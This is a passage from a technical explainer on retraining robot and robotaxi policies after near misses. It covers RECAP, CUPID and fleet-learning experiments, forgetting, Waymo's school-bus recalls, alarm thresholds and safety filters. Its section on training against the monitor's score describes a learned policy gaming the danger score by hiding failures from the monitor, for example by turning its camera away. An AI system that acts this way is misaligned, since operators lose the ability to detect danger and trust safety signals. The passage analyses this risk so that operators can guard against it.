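Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ that taking over also disrupts the robot's work, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as overall speed. Some near misses also happen too quickly for anyone to correct. The warehouse robot had 0.2 seconds to start braking, so a person could only have shown the right response afterwards, by driving a robot through a reconstruction of the scene.

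### Labels of success and failure

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a score for the outcome, so nobody has to demonstrate the right action. The paper by Amin and colleagues introduces RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations and corrections with this kind of score. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed it, compares the three to instruction, coaching and practice.

In RECAP, a person labels each run as a success or a failure. Every step costs one point, and a failed run loses a large number of extra points at the end. A second neural network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score from the camera images and the instruction. Engineers can then judge a stretch of $N$ steps by its advantage:

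$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r$ is the score for a step and $V(o)$ is the predicted remaining score in situation $o$.

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot needs 400 more steps to fold a shirt. Fifty steps later it predicts 320, so the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the advantage is +30. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 420, the advantage would have been −70.

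RECAP marks each action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and trains the policy on both kinds with the mark as an extra input. When the robot is operating, the software always sets the mark to positive. The policy can therefore learn from bad actions without copying them. RECAP also marks all human corrections as positive, which assumes the person was right.

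The score matters for safety because a run with a close call can still count as a success. A warehouse robot might take 1,000 steps to deliver a pallet if it slows down for a worker, and 900 if it squeezes past. Under RECAP's scoring, the careful run gets −1,000 and the close pass gets −900, so training would favour the close pass. A penalty of 500 points for entering the protective separation distance would make the careful run score higher, but only if the robot's sensors had detected the worker.

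### Removing the demonstrations that caused a fault

Sometimes the fault comes from the training data. If some of the people who demonstrated the warehouse task cut corners at shelf ends, the policy may have learned to do the same. *CUPID* (2025), which is also part of Agia's dissertation, describes a way to trace a policy's results back to individual demonstrations.

The method runs the trained policy several times and records which runs succeed. It then uses influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining the model. In simplified form, the influence of demonstration $j$ on performance is

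$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i\, c_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of test runs, $R_i$ is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and $c_{ij}$ is how much the demonstration raised the likelihood of the actions in run $i$. An invented example has two successful and two failed runs:

| Demonstration | $c$ in the successes | $c$ in the failures | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down at shelf ends | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0 | +0.15 |
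| Cuts the corner | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.3 | −0.15 |
| Steers around a ladder | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Engineers would remove the demonstration that cuts the corner and retrain. They can also use the scores to choose which new demonstrations to add. The researchers tested both uses on a real Franka arm and ran simulated tests. They also trained π0 on data selected using a different policy.

An engineer who kept only the highest-scoring data might delete demonstrations of rare cases. The ladder demonstration in the last row has no influence because no test run included a ladder. If ladders appear in one run in 10,000, there is a 99% chance that 100 test runs will include none. Removing data also cannot fix a gap in the data. If nobody has demonstrated a worker stepping out from behind a shelf, engineers have to add that example.

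### How much weight a rare case needs

Adding a few examples of a rare case may change the policy very little, because training reduces the total error over all the data. Suppose 20 of 100,000 examples show a worker stepping out from behind a shelf. A change to the policy would reduce the error on each of those 20 by one unit, but raise the error on every other example by 0.001. It would remove 20 units of error and add about 100, so training would not make it. If each rare example counted 10 times, the same change would remove 200 units and add about 100, so training would make it.

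Engineers often give rare examples more weight by showing them to the policy more often. If they repeat the same 20 clips too many times, the policy may memorise the shelves and clothing in them, so clips of different encounters are more useful than repeats of the same one.

Extra weight also distorts common behaviour when the policy cannot tell a rare case from an ordinary one. Imagine 1,000 recordings in which a faint shadow falls across the floor at a shelf end. In 10 of them a worker then stepped out, and the right action was to brake. In the other 990 the shadow was harmless, and the right action was to drive on. If the images look alike to the policy, and it copies each action in proportion to its weight, it will brake with probability

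$$q = \frac{10w}{10w + 990},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the dangerous cases.

| Weight on dangerous cases | Chance of braking | Dangerous cases in which it brakes (of 10) | Needless stops (of 990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.9 | 91 |
| 100 | 50% | 5.0 | 497 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9.1 | 901 |

With a weight of 100, the robot stops for half of the harmless shadows and drives on in half of the dangerous cases. More weight reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better information, for example from a ceiling camera, could reduce both. Too much weight on new cases can also make a policy lose old skills.

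Published systems control the balance in different ways. *SOP* (2026), a system for training one policy on the experience of several robots, compares the policy's recent error on new and old data. For each task, the share of training examples drawn from new data is

$$\omega = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}}}{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{old}}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the average error and $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that favours new data. The system keeps this share between 20% and 80%. If $\alpha$ were 2 and the errors were 1.5 on new data and 0.5 on old data, the formula would give 92%, and the system would use 80%.

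*Learning While Deploying* draws about half of its examples from old data and half from new data. The old data cover 652.5 hours and the new data about 60, so by the end of the experiment each new hour counted about 11 times as much as each old hour.

Both rules favour new data as a whole, so a single near miss could still have little effect among thousands of ordinary new runs. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* is more selective because it gives extra weight to successful actions in situations that resemble recent failures. None of these rules accounts for how badly someone could have been hurt, so an operator who wants severity to count must add it separately.

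### Four experiments with robot fleets

Four recent experiments show how much robots can improve by learning from their own work. All of them used robots with two arms.

| Source | Robots | Tasks | Human input during retraining | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Four in the shirt experiment | Laundry, espresso and box assembly | Outcome labels, resets and some corrections | More than double the successful runs per hour on the hardest tasks |
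| *SOP* | 10 | Shelf restocking, laundry and box assembly | Corrections, or corrections with outcome labels | 94%, 96% and 98% success |
| *Learning While Deploying* | 16 | Four restocking tasks and four long tasks | Outcome labels and some corrections | Average score up from 76% to 95% |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 16 to 96, depending on the task | Five tabletop tasks | Outcome labels and resets | Average success up from 81% to 97% |

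#### RECAP

Amin and colleagues first trained a general policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then adapted it to each task with more demonstrations and one or more rounds of practice. Compared with the policy before practice, the final version more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry.

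More practice did not always help immediately. In box assembly, each round of practice used 600 runs without help and 360 with corrections. The first round raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes assembled per hour, so an operator who released that update because of its success rate would have had a slower robot. After the second round, the number of boxes per hour rose to about twice the original level.

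The experiment closest to fixing a near miss targeted a single fault. Researchers laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 runs each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. This suggests that outcome labels alone can remove a specific fault if the robot can repeat the situation safely. Staging 1,200 runs would not be safe for some near misses, such as a worker stepping in front of a warehouse robot.

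#### SOP

RECAP collects a batch of runs, retrains the policy and then sends it back to the robots. SOP shortens this cycle by training continuously in the cloud while the robots work and sending them new versions of the policy within seconds to tens of seconds. The researchers tried SOP with both HG-DAgger and RECAP, using one policy for all three kinds of task.

After three hours, the version with HG-DAgger reached the success rates in the table. Both methods did better inside SOP than in their usual form. HG-DAgger did better in restocking, where the gap between the two methods was largest. The researchers think the variety of objects made it hard to learn an accurate value function.

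SOP also offers evidence that a robot's own mistakes are more useful than extra demonstrations. For a policy trained on half the usual data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of work with SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, and several robots may have been working at once, but the difference is large.

Learning was faster with more robots. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking, two took 127 and four took 72. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, although the paper calls the speedup approximately linear. But larger fleets used more robot time in total, with four robots working a combined 287 minutes.

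#### Learning While Deploying

The policy in *Learning While Deploying* began with 652.5 hours of data, about a third of which showed failure. The data included 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways the task could go wrong. Such data could help with near misses, because an operator can collect them before a fault causes trouble in deployment.

The method gives one point for a successful run and nothing for a failed one. A network called a critic learns to score proposed movements, and training shifts the policy towards movements with higher scores. A second network predicts a range of possible scores for each situation, so that averaging does not hide a rare but repeatable success. Replacing this range with a single value lowered the final score on long tasks from 91% to 78%.

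The 16 robots then worked for four hours, collecting about 60 robot-hours of new experience. The researchers compared the result with the policy trained only on demonstrations and with their own versions of RECAP and HG-DAgger.

| Method | Average over all eight tasks | Average over the four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 76% | 68% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 73% |
| RECAP | 85% | 77% |
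| *Learning While Deploying*, old data only | 88% | 79% |
| *Learning While Deploying*, with new experience | 95% | 91% |

The 95% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of runs that succeeded. Each restocking run was scored as a success or a failure. For the long tasks, such as brewing tea or packing shoes, evaluators gave each step one point, half a point if it had a small flaw or needed a single retry, or zero. A robot that completed seven of eight steps would score 88% even if the step it missed was serving the tea. If a task had six steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, only 57% of runs would have no failed step.

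HG-DAgger also scored slightly worse than demonstrations alone at brewing tea, with 60% against 64%. The researchers suggest that corrections from different people may have been inconsistent.

#### Collective Experience Learning

*Learning from Fleet Experience* presents Collective Experience Learning, which needs no expert corrections once the starting policy is ready. People still label each run as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watch for danger, but the policy copies only actions from the robots' own successful runs.

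Failed runs determine which successes the policy studies most:

1. The software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed run.
2. It searches the fleet's successful runs for moments that look similar, and typically picks the 10 closest matches.
3. It adds a second of movement before and after each match.
4. It raises the chance that training will use those actions, and gradually lowers the weight from earlier searches.

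With the paper's usual setting, a match loses half its weight after five or six more searches. Making the weights fade faster or slower gave worse results, as did leaving out the extra second on either side.

The largest experiment used 96 robots to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Over one working day they completed 9,834 runs, and the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had not supplied training data. Across the five tasks, the method beat RECAP by an average of 11.5 percentage points, although this version of RECAP had only one round of improvement. The method also beat remote human operators by 16.7 points.

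The failures were essential to improving the policy. With 16 robots, the full method raised the success rate on phone packing from 79.2% to 86.7%. Training that copied all the policy's successful runs equally, without regard to its failures, lowered the rate to 64.2%.

Fleet size also affected the results. Training with eight robots made the policy worse at packing phones and assembling a stool than it was before training. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. This is a serious limit for rare dangers, because if no robot has handled a situation well, the software has no good action to find.

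The four experiments do not show which signal works best. SOP got its best results from corrections, while *Learning While Deploying* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* did better with other methods. Each team also adapted competing methods to its own robots and tasks. Three of the experiments used robots from AgiBot, whose researchers took part in the work, so independent tests on other robots would be valuable.

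### Collisions, force and damage

Task success was the main measure of the updates in all four experiments, and three also reported speed. None lists collisions, contact forces or damage among its main results. *Learning While Deploying* states that its method does not model safety during execution.

Some of the tests treated dangerous or clumsy movements as task failures. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robot failed if it poked the table while assembling the stool or knocked over the vase while arranging flowers. Amin and colleagues counted a dropped coffee holder or spilled coffee as a failure. These rules discourage some harmful movements, but a single success rate counts a knocked-over vase the same as a badly placed flower. An update could therefore cause more collisions and still appear to be an improvement because it misplaces fewer flowers.

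Speed figures can also mislead. SOP measures throughput as attempts finished per hour, including failures, so a robot that drops a box early raises its throughput by ending the attempt sooner. Amin and colleagues count only successful runs, which means the two papers' figures are not comparable.

The tests were also too small to reveal rare dangers. If an updated policy made a dangerous movement once in 1,000 runs, there would be an 89% chance that it would not appear in 120 trials. An operator could learn more from the thousands of runs in training if the robots also recorded contact forces, gaps to people and switches to the fallback. The score could then include those measurements, so that a close pass no longer counted as a clean success.

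### Waymo's loop and the dispute over simulated data

When a situation is too dangerous to repeat with real people, engineers can rebuild it in simulation and search for a better action. For the warehouse robot, they could try hundreds of responses to the same worker, including earlier braking and a slower approach to the shelf. They could then train the policy to copy the response that left the worker the most room without an unnecessary stop.

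Waymo's training loop turns poor driving on real roads into better examples for the software to copy. An AI model called the Critic flags the poor driving and also checks in simulation whether the new software has fixed the problem.

This approach can turn one close call into many training examples. Engineers can move the pedestrian, change the weather or make another car brake harder without endangering anyone. They can also search for unusual cases across far more driving than people could watch. Waymo's published outline does not include the measurements needed to judge each part, such as how much poor driving the Critic misses or how often a fix that works in simulation also works on the road.

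Koopman objects that AI-generated training and testing may lack ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what was there and what the right response would have been. If a model misclassifies a person in unusual clothing as background, it may generate an alternative that drives too close to them. A critic that makes the same mistake would approve that alternative, and a simulator that makes it would show no collision.

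The danger depends on whether the parts make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the generator's alternatives are bad. If the critic's errors are independent of the generator's and it misses 10% of the bad alternatives, 1% of all alternatives will be bad ones that enter the training data. If the critic has exactly the same blind spots as the generator, it will miss every bad alternative, and the figure will be 10%. Waymo builds its driving software, simulator and Critic on a shared foundation model, so it is important to measure how much their errors overlap.

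Waymo's published account partly addresses this concern. The loop begins with events on real roads, so the company does not rely on AI to invent every problem, and the software must pass a wider safety review after the simulated tests. Waymo can also compare its cars' crash record with that of human drivers, which provides ground truth that does not depend on the Critic's assessments.

The reply is stronger for common dangers than for rare ones. A crash record shows how earlier software performed, and even a large fleet may have met a particular situation only once. The record also cannot show that a generated alternative is correct before a car uses it. Developers could address the objection more directly by having people label a sample of events without seeing the Critic's verdict, and by repeating some simulated fixes on a test track with dummies. If the simulator predicts that a car will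 stop two metres from a dummy and the real car stops half a metre away, engineers have found an error that more simulation might never have revealed.

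## How an update can make a robot less safe

An update can fix the fault behind one near miss and introduce a different one. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, began driving past stopped school buses after a software release in 2025, and US regulators are still examining whether Waymo's fix for this worked.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars had sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then driven on too early.

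The filing traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. An older feature keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would pull away. The filing does not describe the August change as retraining, but a retrained prediction model could cause the same kind of fault.

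| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
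| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into the fix |

Waymo's field monitoring detected the September event, the first known case, about a week after the software's wide release. Every affected car had the fix 56 days later. The company linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows the danger more clearly. This document opened the first investigation, after a media report of an event in Atlanta, also on 22 September. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side. Neither document states whether this was the event that Waymo's monitoring detected.

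*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, cites 19 violations documented by the Austin school district. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. The district told CBT News that Waymo refused to stop operating near schools (*Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*). In December, Waymo said its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

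The January event had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

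NHTSA's November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the reply, notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

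Without that number, an outsider can't tell how much the fix helped. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and the query came almost a year after that. If there had been ten incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 36 school weeks, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had halved. Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret, because the eight months it covers include the summer holidays and many violations never lead to a citation. Still, the later incidents show that the November update did not solve the whole problem.

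### Forgetting older skills

Training a neural network on new examples changes the internal values that produce its existing skills, so the network can lose those skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another, then tested it on all five. They compared this with replay, which mixes some old examples into each new round of training, and with training on all the tasks at once. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit.

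| Task | Separate policy for each task | Trained in turn | In turn, with replay | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | 98 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 33 |
| 4 | 52 | 32 | 96 | 92 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 |
| Average | 87 | 31 | 97 | 83 |

Without replay, the policy did well only on the task it had learned last. Replay prevented this, and the results on five two-armed tasks were similar. Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to stop the average score on earlier tasks from falling, while storing 0.2% led to a drop of about nine points. The old examples also had to appear often enough in training, and the average drop was 21 points when they made up only 5% of the batches.

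A small random sample of stored examples can leave out rare near misses entirely. If 20 of 100,000 stored examples show a worker stepping out from behind a shelf, a random 2% sample has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The operator should therefore keep every example from past near misses and sample only the ordinary data.

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested something close to retraining on near misses. They found the moments in simulation when the policy π0-FAST was uncertain, collected demonstrations of how to finish the task from there, and retrained the policy. The new data came from five of ten tasks. Before retraining, the policy succeeded in 59.8% of runs across all ten.

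| Retraining method | Five tasks with new data | Five other tasks | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| New data only, with much smaller training steps | 34.4% | 91.2% | 62.8% |
| New data only, with elastic weight consolidation | 32.0% | 90.8% | 61.4% |
| New data and all the old data | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |

After training only on the new data, the policy almost never succeeded, even on the tasks the data was meant to improve. This is probably because the new demonstrations began partway through a task, so the policy saw no examples of how to start. An operator who retrained a warehouse robot only on its close calls could run into the same problem.

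Elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to the values that mattered most for the old skills. It adds a penalty to the training error $L$:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_j F_j(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2,$$

where $\theta_{0,j}$ is an internal value before retraining, $\theta_j$ is its new value, $F_j$ estimates how important it was, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In these experiments, a penalty strong enough to protect the old skills also limited what the policy learned from the new data. Replay did better on both.

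Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is for large models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports good retention in simulation, even when the policy replays very little old data. Zhu and colleagues respond that simulated tasks are too alike, that some may have been in the models' original training data, and that such tests use statistics from future tasks, which a real operator wouldn't have.

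Forgetting can also be severe in simulation without replay. In *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), training on ten simulated tasks one after another lowered success on the first nine by 32 to 100 percentage points, and by 85 on average. Both sides largely agree that a modest amount of replay helps a lot.

Replay may not remain the best method for preserving old tasks. *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (November 2026) reports a method that generally preserved them better than a replay-based one. It also reports that LwF, an older method, protected existing skills partly by preventing the policy from learning new ones.

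### Regressions behind a better average

An average can hide a large loss. In the table from Zhu and colleagues, the policy trained on all tasks at once averaged only four points lower than separate policies, but its score on the third task fell from 100 to 33 while its score on the fourth rose from 52 to 92. Zhu and colleagues were comparing training methods rather than an old and a new release, but an operator who compared two releases only by their averages could miss a similar loss.

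An average can even improve while an update creates many new faults. Suppose an operator tests two versions of a policy on 10,000 recorded situations:

| | Situations |
|---|---|
| Old version fails | 200 |
| New version fixes | 140 |
| New version breaks | 60 |
| New version fails | 120 |

An update that fixes 140 failures and causes 60 new ones can lower a robot's failure rate from 2% to 1.2%, but half of the remaining failures are new. If the fixes prevent dropped parcels and the new failures involve braking late for people, the update makes the robot less safe.

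New failures can also be more dangerous than familiar ones of equal severity. Workers who know that the robots brake late near the loading dock may keep clear of them there. If an update moves the fault to the packing area, where the robots have always stopped in time, they will have no reason to be careful.

### New software and old components

The school-bus fault arose because one part of the software changed while another part that relied on it stayed the same. A new prediction model can be more accurate overall and still make a car less safe. Suppose a rule moves the car out of the way whenever the predicted chance that a bus is about to drive off exceeds 50%. For a bus that is letting children off, the old model predicts 30% and the new model predicts 60%. The car now pulls away, although the rule has not changed. These figures are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones.

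NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, issued after seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May 2026. The software had wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the construction zone, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. The filing does not attribute this to an update. In June, Waymo released software that changed the priorities, recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one.

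Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after that fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Waymo stopped its freeway service and issued another recall.

People can be one of the unchanged components. If an update makes cars ask for help more often, remote workers have more chances to make mistakes. Suppose the cars ask about 1,000 stopped school buses a month and workers wrongly answer "No" 1% of the time. Ten cars a month would then drive past a stopped bus. If an update doubled the number of questions and the error rate stayed the same, twenty would, and the error rate might rise if the extra work tired the workers.

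### Alarm thresholds calibrated on the old policy

A new policy can also make a failure detector less reliable. Functional conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold using successful runs of the old policy. If the new policy moves faster or more smoothly, the detector's scores may be higher or lower even when the policy is working well.

Suppose a run's highest failure score averages 0.10 if the run succeeds and 0.30 if it fails, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both cases. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of about 0.20 gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. After an update, the operator keeps the same threshold.

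| | Old policy | New policy, scores 0.08 higher | New policy, scores 0.08 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among successful runs | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| Failures caught | 89% | 99% | 59% |

The operator would quickly notice more false alarms. Lower scores are more dangerous because the robot seems to be working better while the detector misses two in five failures.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robots that use a conformal threshold to decide how much error to allow for. The paper explains that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next. Its remedy is an offset. If the update can raise the score by at most $M$ from any given starting point, so that

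$$s(x_0, \pi_{\text{new}}) \le s(x_0, \pi_{\text{old}}) + M,$$

then a threshold of $q + M$ is safe to use with the new policy, where $q$ is the old threshold.

Increasing this threshold widens the safety margin of a robot that uses it to keep its distance, but it makes a failure detector give fewer alarms. In the example above, raising the threshold by 0.08 would restore the original performance if scores had also risen by 0.08. If scores had not risen at all, the detector would catch only 59% of failures. Recalibrating the detector on runs of the new policy is therefore better, and the operator can collect those runs during a staged release.

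Methods that adjust thresholds continuously may offer only a weak guarantee just after an update. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one such method, AdaptNC, guarantees an average error rate over a long period. An average of 5% over 20 weeks could mean an error every time in the first week and none afterwards.

### People and traffic adapt

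People around a robot may change their behaviour in response to an update. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls the result an endogenous distribution shift, meaning that a change to the robot itself alters the situations it meets.

Suppose workers step in front of a fleet's robots 50,000 times a year, and the robots brake late in one case in 1,000. An update cuts the rate to one in 2,000, which would reduce late stops from 50 to 25 a year if workers stepped out as often as before. But workers notice that the robots stop more reliably and start stepping out 120,000 times a year, so late stops rise to 60. A simulation that replayed recordings from before the update would not show this increase.

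A wider margin can lead to the same problem. Imagine that robots would need a margin of 0.4 metres if people ignored how much room they left. In fact, people cut in closer when a robot leaves more room, which cancels out a share $b$ of the margin. If the operator keeps adjusting it, the next margin is

$$m_{k+1} = 0.4 + b\,m_k.$$

If $b$ is 0.5 and the operator starts with a margin of 0.4 metres, the next values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and the margin eventually settles at 0.8. It is too small at every step before that. If $b$ is 1 or more, the margin never settles.

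According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction*, earlier work on repeated calibration proves that the process will settle under certain conditions, but not that the robot is safe after each update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) aims to guarantee safety after each update. Its method estimates how much a planned update could affect others' behaviour and adjusts the safety limit before the robot uses the new policy.

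This work is mathematical, and in practice it is hard to find a realistic limit on how much people will change their behavior. Some may become more careful around a robot that moves faster, while others may start to test how late it will stop. An operator can measure this by tracking how often people step in front of the robots and how often the robots brake late.

### Training on the monitor's score

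It may seem natural to train a policy to keep its own monitor quiet. The monitor already gives a danger score $s_t$ at every step, so engineers could subtract it from the reward $R$ for completing the task:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R - \lambda \sum_t s_t.$$

Training then favours anything that lowers the score, whether or not it makes the robot safer. A mobile robot penalised for coming close to detected people might learn to turn its camera away from them. An arm penalised for erratic plans might learn to repeat the same failed grasp. Ma and colleagues' small detector already had trouble with this kind of consistent failure in π0, even though no training had encouraged it.

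Suppose a policy fails 100 times in a test, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90 of those cases. Training on the score then cuts the number of failures with an alarm by 80%. This could happen in different ways:

| | Before training | All 72 of those failures prevented | Half prevented, half hidden from the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with an alarm | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| Failures without an alarm | 10 | 10 | 46 |
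| All failures | 100 | 28 | 64 |
| Share the monitor catches | 90% | 64% | 28% |

The operator sees the same drop in alarms in both cases. Even when training prevents all 72 failures, the monitor becomes less useful, because training has removed the failures it could detect. The operator therefore needs a measure of danger that was not used in training, such as ceiling cameras or human review of randomly chosen runs, and also has to retest the monitor on the new policy's failures.

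The closest experiments in robotics penalise a policy whenever a safety system intervenes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) did this with a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. Larger penalties made the robot worse at its task but safer after training, so they reduced real violations as well as interventions. One of the safety systems used a model of the robot's movement to decide when to intervene. A learned detector that works from camera images would probably be easier to fool, so these results are only mildly reassuring about training a policy on such a detector's score.

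### Policies that rely on a safety filter

A policy can come to depend on a safety filter if the filter also corrects the policy's commands during training. A warehouse robot that always stops in time because of its protective field may learn that it can drive quickly towards people without penalty.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence with a small simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The limits on its position were slightly smaller than the figure, so it could not follow the path perfectly without breaking them. The researchers tested a penalty for commands that the filter had to correct:

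$$r' = r - \alpha \lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{applied}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $r$ is the normal reward, $u_{\text{proposed}}$ is the policy's command, $u_{\text{applied}}$ is the command after filtering, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
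| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

When the penalty was small, the drone flew well with the filter on and very badly once the researchers removed it. A penalty weight of 10 eliminated most of this dependence and lowered the score only slightly. But the score only measures how well the drone followed the path. Although larger penalties reduced the number of violations, every version broke the limits at times without the filter, so the drones still needed it to fly safely.

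The researchers also flew a real drone with the filter on. The best policy trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. A policy trained with only a simple penalty for breaking limits scored 312, so most of the improvement did not require filtered training.

Relying on the filter can be dangerous even if it stays on, because no filter works every time. Suppose a filter fails once in every 10,000 cases in which a robot needs it. If the old policy needs the filter 10 times a day, the operator can expect about one failure every three years. If the new policy needs it 200 times a day, the operator can expect about seven failures a year. An operator should therefore compare how often the old and new policies trigger the filter, even if neither has caused a collision.

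Researchers disagree about whether a robot should keep its filter after training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with a filter and an extra reward for safe commands, then removed both. The real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. One reason to remove the filter is that a humanoid has little computing power to spare for checking every movement. *HULK* (2026), which uses a similar method for humanoids that push and carry things, acknowledges that the filter's theoretical guarantee does not carry over to the policy once the filter is removed.

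*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses the common objection that a filter limits what the policy can learn. It proves that, with enough training, a policy can perform as well under a filter as one trained to account for the safety limits. The proof concerns long-run performance, which a team with a week to prepare an update may not have time to reach.

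For a robot that works near people, keeping the filter seems the better choice if the robot's computer can run it fast enough. The operator of an existing fleet usually has a working policy and an installed filter, and needs to retrain the policy to work with the filter. According to *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026), earlier research had not addressed this for humanoid policies that follow whole-body movements. In the drone results, adding the filter to a policy trained without one lowered its score from 222 to 200, which gives some idea of how much a mismatch can reduce performance.

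## Testing and releasing an update

After retraining a policy, an operator needs to find any regressions before they endanger anyone. The operator usually tests the policy on old recordings first, which puts nobody at risk, and releases it to the whole fleet last.

### Replay and simulation

Replay feeds recorded sensor readings to the new policy and logs the actions it proposes. In the warehouse example, engineers can check whether the new policy would have braked within 0.2 seconds of the worker stepping out. They can replay thousands of saved events overnight. Replay also works well for checking whether a new vision model detects people the old one missed.

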